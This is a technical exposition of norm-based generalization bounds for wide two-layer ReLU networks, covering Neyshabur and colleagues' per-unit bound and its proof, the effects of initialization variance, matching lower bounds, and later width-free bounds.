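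The halfway unit has incoming weights (0.894, 0.447) and gives 0.894 on both inputs. It cannot help separate them, so the best solution gives it zero weight. It still increases the size of the features, which makes the linear bound worse. The last row adds units with incoming weights (0.8, −0.6) and (0, 1), whose values on the two inputs are (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8). Each responds to only one input, and together they lower every quantity in the table.

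If training can also choose the hidden weights, the smallest path norm that fits the data is 2.5 at every width from two upward. A single unit cannot fit the data, because its output has the same sign on both inputs. Two units can fit it with a path norm of 2.5 by using the two new directions from the last row. Wider networks cannot do better, because the network's outputs on the two inputs must differ by 2, and no incoming vector of length 1 makes a unit's outputs differ by more than 0.8. When the hidden weights are fixed, extra units help whenever they supply better directions than the existing ones. A later section covers random features, which give exact curves for this effect.

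### Weight decay and the largest margin

In *Regularization Matters*, Wei, Lee and colleagues (2020) turned the nesting argument into a theorem about networks trained with weight decay. Their objective for two classes is the logistic loss, the average of log(1 + e^(−margin)), plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. The normalized margin of a two-layer network is its smallest training margin divided by the sum of its squared weights, so rescaling the whole network does not change it. Let γ\*(h) be the largest normalized margin a network of width h can reach. They first show that if some network of that width classifies all the training data correctly, the normalized margin of the objective's global minimizer approaches γ\*(h) as λ goes to zero.

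The proof compares two networks of equal size. Let B² be the sum of squared weights of the minimizer and γ its normalized margin. Rescale the network with the largest margin until its squared weights also add up to B². The penalties are then equal, so the minimizer must have the smaller logistic loss. Its worst example alone contributes about e^(−B²γ)/n to that loss, while the other network's loss is at most about e^(−B²γ\*). Comparing the two gives

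γ ≥ γ\* − ln(n)/B², approximately.

As λ goes to zero, B grows without limit and the difference vanishes.

Regularization must be extremely weak for this inequality to guarantee a margin close to the best. With n = 10,000, ln(n) is 9.2, so the inequality guarantees a margin within ten percent of the best only when B²γ\* reaches about 92. At that size the logistic loss is around 10⁻⁴⁰, whereas Neyshabur and colleagues stopped training their two-layer networks at a loss of 0.01. A second theorem has much weaker requirements. If λ is small enough (polynomial in 1/n and γ\*), a two-layer network whose regularized loss is within a factor of two of the minimum has at least a twentieth of the largest margin.

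Wei and colleagues then combine the margin result with an existing capacity bound without h. For two-layer networks, the test error of the minimizer, in the limit of small λ, is at most a constant times

(largest input norm)/(γ\*(h)√n)

plus a smaller term. The width appears only through γ\*(h), and nesting gives γ\*(1) ≤ γ\*(2) ≤ γ\*(3) and so on. The theorem also covers deeper ReLU networks, where widening any layer cannot lower the largest margin. Wei and colleagues contrast this with linear prediction, in which adding features increases the norm of the data and may worsen the bound, as the halfway unit did above.

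The improvement stops by n + 1 hidden units, however, because if a network of unrestricted width attains the largest margin, a network with n + 1 units does too. A network's outputs on n examples form a point in n-dimensional space, and this point is a weighted average of the points that single units with the same total path norm can produce. By Carathéodory's theorem, at most n + 1 of those points are needed for the average. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, γ\* can therefore keep rising up to 50,001 units. The widest networks of Neyshabur and colleagues had 32,768 units, which is below that limit. If the normalized margin of trained networks keeps rising beyond n + 1 units, training must be getting closer to an optimum that no longer changes.

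The experiments are consistent with the direction of the theorem. On synthetic data generated by a network with ten hidden units, Wei and colleagues trained two-layer networks with 16 to 1,024 units and a small amount of weight decay. On MNIST they used 64 to 32,768 units. In both cases the normalized margin rose with width and the test error fell. The MNIST curve is noisy and uses one run for each width. The synthetic curve averages only the runs that reached zero training error, which excludes some of the narrower networks.

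A larger margin also requires hidden units that suit the data, which width alone does not provide. Wei and colleagues constructed a problem in which only the first two of d coordinates carry information. These two are (±1, 0) for examples with label 1 and (0, ±1) for examples with label −1, while all other coordinates are random signs. Four hidden units can compute |x₁| − |x₂|, which has a margin of 1 on every example. Their squared weights add up to 8, so γ\* is at least 1/8 however many noise coordinates there are, and the error bound is of order √(d/n). The comparison was a kernel method, which is a linear model on the fixed features of an infinitely wide random network. With fewer than about d² examples, any such model built from the training data misclassifies a constant share of new examples.

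### Error bounds that fall as 1/h

The margin result shows only that the guarantee cannot get worse as the network gets wider. Other results contain an explicit term that shrinks as the width h grows, but it shrinks because wider networks fit the data better, while the complexity term stays the same.

*A Priori Estimates of the Population Risk for Two-layer Neural Networks* (E, Ma and Wu, 2018) bounds the error using a norm of the target function instead of the weights found by training. Suppose the target is an average over infinitely many hidden units, each with incoming weights of size 1. Its Barron norm M is the root mean square of the outgoing weights, in the representation that makes this value smallest. Averaging h of these units drawn at random approximates the target with a squared error proportional to M²/h, just as the mean of a random sample approaches the population mean. For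 every width h, some choice of h units has squared error at most 3M²/h and path norm at most 2M.

For a network that minimizes the squared loss plus λ times the path norm, the expected squared error on new data is then at most a constant times

M²/h + λM + (M + √ln(n/δ))/√n.

Here λ must be at least of order √(ln d/n). The width appears only in the first term, which measures how well a network of width h and moderate path norm can represent the target. Once h exceeds about √n, or 100 units for 10,000 examples, the other terms dominate, so extra units barely change the bound. E and colleagues note that their result does not need the well-separated data on which the margin theorem relies.

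Liu and colleagues prove a bound of the same shape for noisy labels, with the term

R² d² n^(−(d+2)/(2d+2))

replacing the slower 1/√n rate. R is a cap on both the path norm and the Barron norm of the target, inputs have bounded coordinates, and d is at least 5. The exponent is 7/12 for d = 5 and approaches 1/2 as d grows. The faster rate comes with a factor of d², which is 25 for d = 5. Leaving other constants aside, the gain of n^(1/12) outweighs that factor only when n exceeds about 6 × 10¹⁶. The term that falls with width is again R²/h.

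Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, remove the penalty altogether and require only that every weight lie between −1 and 1. They consider two-class data in which the classes are a positive distance apart. Suppose that some network with W₀ units, obeying the same limits on its weights, gives every possible example a margin of at least c. For ReLU networks of any width h ≥ W₀ + 1, they show that every network minimizing the logistic loss has a test error of order at most

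W₀/(ch) + d(W₀ + c)√(ln 4d)/(c√n) + √(ln(2/δ)/n).

The error bound therefore falls when either h or n grows, although both must be large for it to be small.

The proof builds the wide network from copies of the small one. A wide network has room for k = ⌊h/(W₀ + 1)⌋ copies, each with an extra unit that supplies a constant offset. Summing the copies multiplies every margin by k, so the minimum loss is at most e^(−kc) per example. With W₀ = 10, c = 1 and h = 1,100, there are 100 copies and every margin is at least 100. Because any minimizer's loss is at least this low, only a tiny share of the training examples can have margins below kc/2. The complexity of the class also grows in proportion to h, because limits on individual weights are the p = ∞ case above. But the margins grow at the same rate, so h cancels from the ratio in the bound's second term. The bound shrinks with width because the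 share of training examples with small margins falls.

The bound here improves because larger outputs fit the training data more decisively, not because the weights are smaller. The total size of the weights can grow with h. The constants in the proof are also so large that, with W₀ = 10, c = 1 and d = 10, the second term falls to 0.1 only at about 53 billion examples.

Yu and colleagues also show that width cannot always make up for a lack of data. For some distributions that a ReLU network of width W₀ classifies perfectly, some minimizers have poor accuracy when there are fewer than roughly dW₀ training examples, however wide the trained network is. With the squared loss, there are distributions on which some minimizers are no better than chance once the network is wide enough for the given sample. This loss reaches its minimum as soon as the outputs equal the labels, so it does not favour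 larger margins, and limits on individual weights do little to exclude bad fits in a wide network. Wei and colleagues show that adding weak weight decay to the squared loss instead leads to a fit with the smallest norm, provided that an exact fit exists.

### Training may not find the best solution

All these guarantees apply to a network that minimizes, or nearly minimizes, some objective over all possible weights. The objective is not convex in the weights of a finite network, so gradient descent may reach a worse solution. In the two-point example, the fits with path norms of 5 and 2.5 both have zero training error, so the training loss alone does not favour the one with the smaller norm.

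Wei and colleagues prove that a noisy form of gradient descent reaches the global minimum in polynomial time, but only for infinitely wide two-layer networks with activations smoother than the ReLU. Liu and colleagues assume that a global minimum is available, noting that finding one can be NP-hard. For networks with more than n + 1 units, they also give an equivalent convex problem, which a standard solver can handle when the data have very few dimensions. The problem grows quickly, and their formula gives about 26 million variables for 100 examples in three dimensions. Liu and colleagues describe the method as inefficient and unstable compared with a kernel method.

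Wei and colleagues trained a two-layer network on 200 synthetic examples twice from the same large random initialization, once with a penalty on large weights (weight decay) and once without. Training error reached zero within 50 steps, but they continued for 20,000. With weight decay, the network moved further from its initial weights and ended with a larger margin and better test accuracy. Without it, few hidden units changed which examples they responded to, so the network behaved much like a linear model on its initial features. Both networks could represent the larger-margin solution, but training without weight decay did not reach it, even though it fit the data exactly.

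## The two-layer bound that falls as units are added

The bounds in the previous section hold for weights that minimize some objective, but training may not reach those weights. Neyshabur and colleagues instead measured the layers of trained two-layer networks, defined a class of networks to match those measurements, and proved a bound for that class. For the trained networks, the bound kept falling as width grew from 64 to 32,768 hidden units.

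### A class with caps on every unit

The measurements determined how the class limits each layer. In the hidden layer, the distance from initialization ‖U − U⁰‖_F falls as the network gets wider, while the norm ‖U‖_F eventually rises. In the output layer, ‖V‖_F and ‖V − V⁰‖_F are close to each other and both fall slightly, so subtracting the initial weights would gain little. The class therefore limits how far the hidden weights move and how large the output weights are. It has separate limits for every hidden unit j:

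‖uⱼ − uⱼ⁰‖ ≤ βⱼ and ‖vⱼ‖ ≤ αⱼ

So βⱼ caps the unit capacity and αⱼ caps the unit impact. Neyshabur and colleagues compare each hidden unit to a simple linear classifier and the output layer to a vote among these classifiers. αⱼ then limits the weight of unit j's vote, and βⱼ limits how far training could adapt the unit to the data.

Let X be the matrix whose columns are the n training inputs. For caps fixed before training, their first theorem is

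R(ℓγ∘F) ≤ (2√(2c) + 2)/(γn) · Σⱼ αⱼ(βⱼ‖X‖_F + ‖uⱼ⁰X‖).

The sum has two parts:

- The distance term, Σⱼ αⱼβⱼ‖X‖_F, is the path norm measured from initialization, multiplied by the size of the data.
- The initial-weight term, Σⱼ αⱼ‖uⱼ⁰X‖, depends on the random features that the network had before training. The vector uⱼ⁰X lists the values ⟨uⱼ⁰, xᵢ⟩ for all training inputs.

Both ‖X‖_F and ‖uⱼ⁰X‖ grow like √n, so after division by n the bound shrinks like 1/√n, as it does for linear functions.

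### The proof

The path-norm proof in the previous section rescaled every unit so that its incoming weight vector had length 1, which works only for norms measured from zero. Neyshabur and colleagues instead remove the loss one example at a time.

1. Take one example x and average over the two values of its random sign. The result contains the difference ℓγ(f(x)) − ℓγ(f′(x)), where f and f′ are the best networks for the two signs. The ramp loss depends on only two scores, that of the correct class and the highest of the others. The difference is therefore at most √2/γ times ‖f(x) − f′(x)‖.
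2. Split that distance over the hidden units. If one changes the output weights first and the hidden weights afterwards, unit j contributes at most |⟨uⱼ, x⟩| · ‖vⱼ − vⱼ′‖ + αⱼ · |⟨uⱼ − uⱼ′, x⟩|. The ReLU drops out because it never enlarges a value or a difference.
3. Add and subtract the initial weights. This gives |⟨uⱼ, x⟩| ≤ |⟨uⱼ⁰, x⟩| + βⱼ‖x‖, in which nothing depends on the trained weights any more.
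4. Put random signs back. The length of a vector is at most √2 times its average absolute match with random signs, so the example's contribution becomes linear in vⱼ and uⱼ. Repeating this for all n examples leaves two linear problems for every unit, which the worked example in the first section solves. Choosing vⱼ contributes at most √(2c) · αⱼ(βⱼ‖X‖_F + ‖uⱼ⁰X‖), and choosing uⱼ contributes at most αⱼβⱼ‖X‖_F. The fixed vector uⱼ⁰ adds nothing to the problem for uⱼ, because its match with random signs averages zero.

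Earlier proofs split the change over layers and summarized each layer by the largest factor it can stretch a vector by. Splitting over units keeps more information, because each unit is just a linear function followed by a ReLU.

Step 4 has a gap as published. After step 2, each unit has its own absolute value, but all units share the random signs in step 4, so the signs recover only the absolute value of the total. If one unit's change raises the output and another's lowers it by the same amount, the total is zero even though the separate absolute values are not.

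A different order of steps closes the gap. An inequality by Andreas Maurer removes the loss from the whole vector of scores at once and leaves

(2/(γn)) · E[ max Σᵢ ⟨ξᵢ, f(xᵢ)⟩ ],

with c random signs in each ξᵢ. The output f is a sum over hidden units and each unit has its own caps, so the maximum splits exactly into h separate ones. For unit j, the initial features contribute at most √c · αⱼ‖uⱼ⁰X‖. The change from the initial features contributes at most √(5c) · αⱼβⱼ‖X‖_F, by an estimate that Lei and Xie prove for a single unit. The bound keeps its form and only the constants change. For ten classes, the published factor is 11 for both terms, and the repaired proof gives 14 for the distance term and 6 for the initial-weight term.

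### How the distance term scales with width

Width affects the distance term only through Σⱼ αⱼβⱼ. A wider network has more terms in this sum, so the sum falls only if the average product αⱼβⱼ shrinks faster than 1/h.

Suppose all units have the same α and the same β, both proportional to h^(−a). Then

Σⱼ αⱼβⱼ ∝ h · h^(−2a) = h^(1 − 2a).

If α and β both equal 1 at 64 units, the sum is 64. With a = 0.6, both fall to 0.0237 at 32,768 units, and the sum falls to about 18, or 29 percent of its value at 64 units. Over the same range, the sum stays at 64 with a = 0.5 and rises about 3.5-fold, to 223, with a = 0.4. If α and β shrink at different rates, the sum falls whenever their exponents add up to more than 1.

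Whether the bound rises or falls with width therefore depends on a fairly small difference in the exponents, which the theorem does not determine. Neyshabur and colleagues report that both quantities shrink faster than 1/√h in their trained networks. The unit impact must shrink only slightly faster, because ‖V‖_F = √(Σⱼ αⱼ²) falls only slightly over the range of widths.

The new bound improves on its predecessors by multiplying the distance each unit moves by that unit's own output weights. The 2017 spectral bound instead multiplies the total distance moved by the norm of the whole output layer. With the same numbers and a = 0.6, its main term, ‖V‖₂ · Σⱼβⱼ, rises about 6.5-fold from 64 to 32,768 units.

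### When the initial-weight term stays bounded

The initial-weight term depends on the variance of the random hidden weights. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) derived two variances for ReLU networks, and the name Kaiming initialization covers both. A variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the layer, which is 2/d for the hidden layer, keeps signals the same size as they pass forward. A variance of 2 divided by the number of outputs, here 2/h, keeps gradients the same size as they pass backward. He and colleagues found that either choice let all their networks train, but the two affect this bound very differently.

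With variance 2/d, the typical size of ⟨uⱼ⁰, x⟩ is √(2/d) · ‖x‖ at every width. The initial-weight term is then about

√(2/d) · ‖X‖_F · Σⱼαⱼ.

If all units have the same impact, Σⱼαⱼ equals √h · ‖V‖_F, so the term grows like √h even when ‖V‖_F stays constant. The term would stay bounded only if each αⱼ shrank at least as fast as 1/h.

When the initial weights have variance 2/h, the typical size of ⟨uⱼ⁰, x⟩ is √(2/h) · ‖x‖. The smaller initial weights offset the growth of the sum, so the term is at most about √2 · ‖V‖_F · ‖X‖_F. It stays bounded as long as ‖V‖_F does.

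The table gives the factor by which each term changes between 64 and 32,768 hidden units when all units are alike.

| α and β proportional to | Distance term | Initial-weight term, variance 2/d | Initial-weight term, variance 2/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| h^(−0.6) | 0.29 | 12 | 0.54 |
| h^(−0.5) | 1 | 23 | 1 |
| h^(−0.4) | 3.5 | 42 | 1.9 |

Lei and Xie state that the size of the initial features does not grow with width under Kaiming initialization. By this calculation, that is true for a variance of 2/h but not for 2/d.

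If the output weights follow the same backward rule as the hidden weights, their variance is 2/c and ‖V⁰‖_F is about √(2h). The initial-weight term then grows like √h again, even with variance 2/h in the hidden layer, unless training shrinks the output weights. Like the path norm of an untrained network, this term does not account for cancellation between units, so it exceeds the size of the untrained outputs by a factor of order √h. Therefore, if training leaves the output weights at least as large as they started, the term can stay bounded only when the untrained outputs shrink like 1/√h.

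Neyshabur and colleagues do not state the variance of their initial weights, but their measurements fit a variance proportional to 1/d. For CIFAR-10, a variance of 2/h would give ‖U⁰‖_F ≈ 78 at every width, and ‖U⁰‖₂ would fall from 11 at 64 units to 1.9 at 32,768. But in the trained networks, both norms of the hidden layer eventually rise with width, and the paper attributes the rise in the Frobenius norm to the random initialization.

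However, the variance was probably below 2/d. A variance of 2/d would make ‖U⁰‖_F 256 in the widest network, but Neyshabur and colleagues plot these norms on an axis whose labels double and end at 80, so the next would be 160. A variance of 1/(3d), the default in PyTorch, would give a norm of 105.

So the initial-weight term probably grew with width in these experiments, and the whole bound can have fallen only because the distance term was large enough to outweigh it. An invented example shows how long this can last. In terms of layer norms, the sum of the two terms is at most about

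‖V‖_F · (‖U − U⁰‖_F + √(2h/d)) · ‖X‖_F

for variance 2/d. For CIFAR-10, √(2h/d) is 0.2 at 64 units and 4.6 at 32,768. Let α and β be proportional to h^(−0.6), and let ‖U − U⁰‖_F be 20 at 64 units. It is then 10.7 at 32,768 units, where the whole expression is 41 percent of its value at 64. It reaches its minimum at about 42,000 units and rises afterwards. With variance 1/(3d), the minimum moves to about 190,000 units. A bound of this form can thus fall over the entire measured range and still rise later.

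### From fixed caps to trained networks

The theorem above needs caps chosen before training. To cover every possible trained network, Neyshabur and colleagues use the method described in the first section to prove the bound for a long list of caps at once. For any set of unit impacts, the list must contain an entry that is at least as large for every unit but only slightly larger in total norm.

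The proof builds the list by rounding. If ‖V‖_F is at most C, it rounds each αⱼ² up to a multiple of the step C²/K, where K is a whole number. Rounding can add up to one step per unit, so K must be proportional to h to keep the sum of squares from growing much. The proof allows the sum to grow by about 6 percent, which takes K ≈ 16.5h. The number of entries is the number of ways to distribute the steps among h units, which is at most e^(5h). A second list of the same length covers the unit capacities.

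The logarithm of the number of entries goes into the confidence term. With probability at least 1 − δ, every two-layer network of width h then satisfies

L₀(f) ≤ L̂γ(f) + A + B, where

A = 3√2(√(2c) + 1) · (‖V‖_F + 1) · (‖U − U⁰‖_F‖X‖_F + ‖U⁰X‖_F + 1)/(γn)

B = 3√((5h + ln(γ√n/δ))/n).

The 1s added in A come from a further list, for the total norms. (The lemma with these constants has γ√n in the denominator of A, apparently a misprint, since the resulting theorem has γn.) A contains products of layer norms instead of the sum over units, which makes the distance term larger unless αⱼ is proportional to βⱼ.

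B is the √(h/n) term expected, from the first section, for a class with a separate cap on each unit. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 examples, it is 0.24 at 64 units and 5.4 at 32,768. It reaches 1 at about 1,100 units, so above that width the bound is vacuous however small the norms are. Neyshabur and colleagues suggest that this term may be an artefact of the proof, and later bounds avoid it.

Their own variant of the theorem shortens the list by rounding αⱼᵖ, for some p ≥ 2, instead of αⱼ². When p is large, even a big increase in αⱼᵖ is a modest increase in αⱼ, so a few coarse steps are enough. Up to logarithms, B shrinks to √(h/(eᵖn)), which no longer grows with h when p = ln h. At 32,768 units, with γ = 1 and δ = 0.01, B is about 0.08 instead of 5.4.

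In exchange, A gets larger. Its numerical constant is seven times as big, and the variant replaces ‖V‖_F with

h^(1/2 − 1/p) · (Σⱼ αⱼᵖ)^(1/p),

and ‖U − U⁰‖_F with the same expression in βⱼ. If all units are alike, these equal the Frobenius norms. If a single unit has all the weight, the new norm with p = ln h is larger by a factor of √h/e, which is 67 at 32,768 units. The variant therefore suits the dense hidden layers that training usually produces. It leaves ‖U⁰X‖_F in place, so with an initial variance proportional to 1/d, one part of A still contains a factor that grows like √h.

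### A matching lower bound

For this class of networks, no proof can improve the distance term by more than a constant factor. With one output and zero initial weights, a short argument is enough. Give every hidden unit incoming weights in the same direction, uⱼ = βⱼu with ‖u‖ = 1, and give all output weights their full size and the same sign. The network then computes

±(Σⱼ αⱼβⱼ) · [⟨u, x⟩]₊.

Because t = [t]₊ − [−t]₊, a single ReLU unit can match random signs at least half as well as a linear function can. The complexity of the class is therefore at least Σⱼ αⱼβⱼ‖X‖_F/(2√2 · n), for any training inputs and any width. Lei and Xie use the same identity in their own lower bound, which also allows nonzero initial weights.

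Neyshabur and colleagues prove a harder version in which the spectral norm ‖U − U⁰‖₂ must also be at most the largest βⱼ. The short argument no longer works, because a matrix with h identical rows has a spectral norm √h times the length of one row. Their theorem assumes one output, zero initial weights and h = d ≤ n, and it holds for a specially constructed training set. When d is a power of two that divides n, the construction is as follows.

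1. The inputs are the d coordinate vectors, each repeated n/d times.
2. For each coordinate, add up the random signs of its copies. The total is typically about √(n/d) in size.
3. Take a Hadamard matrix, a square matrix whose entries are all ±1/√d and whose columns are perpendicular. If the total for coordinate k is positive, use column k as the h hidden weights on that coordinate, with entry j multiplied by βⱼ. If the total is negative, set those weights to zero.
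4. Set every output weight to αⱼ. The output for coordinate k is then the sum of αⱼβⱼ/√d over the units whose entry in the column is positive. Either the column or its negative makes this at least Σⱼ αⱼβⱼ/(2√d), so choose the better one in advance.

The network's output is positive where the signs have a positive sum and zero elsewhere. Summing over all coordinates gives a complexity of at least 0.18 · Σⱼ αⱼβⱼ/√n. Because the columns are perpendicular, the spectral norm stays within its cap.

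If we know only that ‖V‖₂ ≤ s₁ and ‖U‖₂ ≤ s₂, the complexity can be as large as a constant times s₁s₂√h · ‖X‖_F/n. A bound that uses only the two spectral norms must therefore contain a factor of √h, which explains part of the difficulty with the older bounds. The previous best lower bound, from the 2017 spectral paper, lacked this factor. Without the ReLU, the network would be a single linear function whose weight vector has length at most s₁s₂, and its complexity would not grow with width.

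The initial-weight term is also necessary for this class. If every βⱼ is zero, only the output weights can vary, so the network is a linear combination of fixed random features. Since each output weight can take either sign, the complexity is then at least of order Σⱼ αⱼ‖[uⱼ⁰X]₊‖/n. For random initial weights, ‖[uⱼ⁰X]₊‖ is typically about ‖uⱼ⁰X‖/√2.

Both lower bounds apply to the class as a whole. They show that some network within the caps can fit random signs this well, but a particular trained network with the same norms may have a much smaller generalization gap.

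### The measured curve

Besides the CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks described in the first section, Neyshabur and colleagues trained networks of the same 13 widths on MNIST. All runs used batches of 64 examples, a momentum of 0.9, and a fixed step size of 0.01 for MNIST and 0.001 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Each run stopped when the cross-entropy loss reached 0.01 or after 1,000 epochs, whichever came first.

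Under this stopping rule, all networks that reach the target have the same training loss but not necessarily the same training time. Wider networks needed fewer epochs on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They also ended closer to their initialization, but the experiments do not separate the effect of width on this distance from the effect of training time.

On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, only the new bound, of the six compared, fell as width increased over the whole range. On CIFAR-10 it was also consistently lower than the other norm-based bounds, and with more than 1,024 units it was lower than the bound based on parameter count. The measurements of the individual layers looked similar on all three datasets.

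Like the older bounds, the new one is vacuous at every width, and the constants alone make this hard to avoid. With ten classes, 50,000 inputs of norm 1 and γ = 1, the term A is at least

0.10 · (‖V‖_F + 1) · ‖U − U⁰‖_F,

so the product of the two norm factors must be below about 10 for the bound to be below 1. Norms of 10 in both layers already give a value of 11. On MNIST, the lowest effective capacity marked on the axis is 10¹⁰, which corresponds to a bound of about 400 with 60,000 examples.

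The looseness also affects the shape of the curve, which falls partly because its falling term, A, is so large. On CIFAR-10, the √(h/n) term contributes 5.4, which is negligible next to values of order 1,000 or more. If better constants reduced A a thousandfold and left B unchanged, B would dominate in the widest networks and the total would rise with width.

Neyshabur and colleagues also compared two networks of the same type, one trained on the true labels and the other on random labels. They divided each network's training margins by their complexity measure. A larger normalized margin means a smaller bound. The normalized margins were generally larger for the network trained on true labels, as its better generalization would suggest, so the measure also responds to a difference unrelated to width.

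The paper's claims became more cautious between versions. The May 2018 abstract describes a bound that correlates with test error as networks grow and "could potentially explain" why larger networks generalize better. The conference version, *The Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Li and colleagues, 2019), limits the correlation to "the range reported in the experiments" and states that the bound "could partly explain" the improvement. The narrower wording fits the formula, because √(h/n) keeps growing beyond that range, as does the size of the initial features when the initial variance is proportional to 1/d. The 2018 version leaves open whether optimization algorithms generally converge to networks with low complexity in this sense.

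## Later two-layer bounds that remove the remaining width terms

The √(h/n) term in the bound of Neyshabur and colleagues comes from giving every hidden unit its own caps. Capping only the norms of whole layers avoids this term, because listing the possible caps for two or three norms adds almost nothing to a bound. However, it makes the complexity of the class harder to calculate. When each unit has its own caps, finding the best match to the random signs splits into h small problems. A cap on the whole layer prevents this split, because the network can put its movement and its output weights into whichever units fit the signs best, and the proof has to account for that choice.

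In this section, b is a cap on ‖V‖_F and B is a cap on the hidden weights, in whichever norm is under discussion.

### Which norms can be enough

Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2022), in *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, studied which limits on the norm of U give a guarantee that holds at any width. They considered networks with one output and measured the norms from zero.

For ReLU networks, a cap on the spectral norm is too weak to remove the dependence on width. If ‖U‖₂ ≤ B, the inputs have norm at most 1 and the input dimension is high enough, the class can shatter b²B²h/ε² inputs with margin ε, up to a constant factor. That is, for every way of labelling those inputs + or −, some network in the class has outputs at least ε above a common threshold on the + inputs and at least ε below it on the − inputs. Learning to accuracy ε over all data distributions therefore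 needs at least this order of examples, a number that grows at least in proportion to h. The √h lower bound in the previous section was weaker evidence, because it concerned the Rademacher complexity of the outputs. That complexity can be high merely because the outputs are large, which a bounded loss mostly ignores.

Vardi and colleagues illustrate the cause with an h × h matrix whose entries are random signs divided by √h. Its spectral norm stays below a constant as h grows, because the signs mostly cancel. Two ReLU units can compute an absolute value, since |t| = [t]₊ + [−t]₊. Taking the absolute value of each entry makes every entry 1/√h and raises the spectral norm to √h. The Frobenius norm is √h in both cases, so a fixed cap on it excludes such matrices when h is large.

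A bound on the Frobenius norm, ‖U‖_F ≤ B, is enough to bring the complexity down to ε at any width with about b²B²/ε² examples, times a power of ln n. This holds for every Lipschitz activation that acts on each unit separately ("element-wise") and is zero at zero. Lipschitz means that the activation's output changes at most a fixed number of times as fast as its input.

Very smooth activations are an exception. A spectral cap suffices for them, but the resulting bound can be enormous. For a smoothed ReLU with sharpness parameter r, and with B = 1, the complexity bound is about 2b/√n when r = 1 and about 13,700b/√n when r = 3. The bound becomes useless as the activation approaches the ReLU.

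These bounds don't help much with trained networks, because ‖U‖_F includes the random initial weights. Vardi and colleagues left open whether a similar bound holds with the distance from initialization in place of ‖U‖_F.

### Describing a network in few bits

The first answer for ReLU networks used a technique from *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks via Approximate Description Length* (Daniely and Granot, 2019). Suppose a sender describes a function to a receiver with a random string of bits. The receiver's reconstruction must be correct on average at every input, with a standard deviation of at most 1. The approximate description length N is the number of bits this takes. Averaging k independent reconstructions lowers the standard deviation to 1/√k and takes kN bits, so 2^(kN) functions are enough to approximate the whole class to that accuracy. The argument for finite classes then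 bounds the generalization gap by about √(N/n), times a logarithmic factor.

For a linear function, N depends mainly on the norm of the weights. The sender picks coordinates at random, favouring the large ones, and sends only those. For inputs of norm 1 and a weight vector of norm 5, 51 coordinates are enough. If the vector has a million coordinates, each one sent takes 48 bits, for a total of 2,448 bits. The size of the vector affects this total only through the bits needed to identify each coordinate sent.

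This technique suits the distance from initialization because the sender and receiver can both know U⁰ in advance, so the sender has to describe only U − U⁰. In 2019 Daniely and Granot applied the idea to networks of constant depth whose layers have d units and whose inputs have d coordinates between −1 and 1. If each layer moves a Frobenius distance of at most R from its initialization, about dR²/ε² examples suffice, whereas the 2017 spectral bound gives d²R²/ε². The proof covers the sigmoid and a smoothed ReLU but not the ReLU itself.

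The ReLU is a problem because an estimate that is correct on average before the activation may not be correct on average after it. If the true input to a unit is 0 and the estimate is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the ReLU's output averages 1/2 instead of 0.

Daniely and Granot (2022), in *On the Sample Complexity of Two-Layer Networks*, solve this with a chain of increasingly accurate estimates:

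1. Start with a coarse estimate of the unit's output, then add the correction from coarse to finer, from finer to finer still, and so on.
2. Send only one of these corrections, chosen at random. Choose correction i with probability 2^(−i) and multiply it by 2^i, so that the average is right.
3. Each correction takes about twice as many bits as the one before but is half as likely, so all of them add the same amount to the expected length.
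4. After log₂ n corrections, close the remaining gap by sending the unit's value on every training input. This takes on the order of n numbers but happens with probability 1/n.

The rest is addition. For inputs of length 1, the sender can describe the change in unit j's contribution with variance vⱼ², using about βⱼ² bits. Over all units, the variances add up to ‖V‖_F² and the bits to ‖U − U⁰‖_F², so h remains only inside logarithms. The initial hidden units act as fixed features, and describing the output weights on them takes about ‖V‖_F²‖U⁰‖₂² bits. The resulting bound on the gap is of order

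‖V‖_F · (‖U − U⁰‖_F + ‖U⁰‖₂) · (largest input norm)/√n,

times logarithms. It holds for one output and any Lipschitz element-wise activation, and the √(h/n) term is gone. The constants and logarithms are hard to track, however, and Lei and Xie leave this bound out of their numerical comparison for that reason.

### Removing the logarithm for smooth activations

Magen and Shamir (2023), in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*, remove the logarithm of h as well. They assume that the activation is zero at zero, that its slope is at most L, and that the slope itself changes at most μ times as fast as the input. For one output and inputs of norm at most 1, the complexity is then of order

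(1 + b · (L‖U⁰‖₂ + (L + μ) · B · (1 + ‖U⁰‖₂)))/√n,

where B caps the distance ‖U − U⁰‖_F. The remaining logarithms involve n and the norms, but not h or d.

The slope of the ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, so no finite μ works. Approximating the ReLU with a smooth function such as ln(1 + e^(st))/s restores the dependence on width. This function differs from the ReLU by at most 0.69/s and has μ = s/4, but over h units the errors can add up to 0.69 · √h · ‖V‖_F/s. Keeping the total error fixed requires s, and therefore μ, to grow like √h. Magen and Shamir do not know whether smoothness is necessary.

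The bounds from 2022 and 2023 are nearly or fully free of width only when ‖U⁰‖₂ is fixed. With an initial variance of 2/d, this norm grows like √h once the network is much wider than the input. A better proof cannot remove this dependence in general. Magen and Shamir point out that if the hidden weights never move and the activation is the identity, the class can still contain all linear functions with norm up to b‖U⁰‖₂.

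### Activations that combine several units

The element-wise assumption is essential. Daniely and Granot construct a Lipschitz activation that acts on all h hidden values jointly, and show that the resulting class can shatter a number of inputs proportional to h. The norm caps depend only on d, but the width h can be exponential in d.

Magen and Shamir go further by replacing everything after the hidden weights with one fixed Lipschitz function of all the units. When distances are measured from zero, a finite number of examples, exponential in B²/ε², is enough at any width. No finite number is enough for all widths when distances are measured from a nonzero U⁰. For any n, there is a U⁰ with spectral norm 2.8ε such that networks with 2n units, all within Frobenius distance 1 of U⁰, shatter n inputs.

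The construction works like a lookup table. U⁰ maps each input to a code for its index, from 1 to n. The change in the weights adds the same vector to the hidden values of every input, and that vector encodes the list of all n labels. The fixed function uses both codes to output the label with the right index. Small initial weights are therefore enough to make a small change in the weights highly expressive, if the function after the hidden layer can combine the units freely.

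This rules out a guarantee by uniform convergence, but it does not rule out learning. Magen and Shamir give a version in which the fixed function is convex. At any width, stochastic gradient descent then comes within B/√n of the best average loss in the class, even though training and test loss are far apart for some weights in the class.

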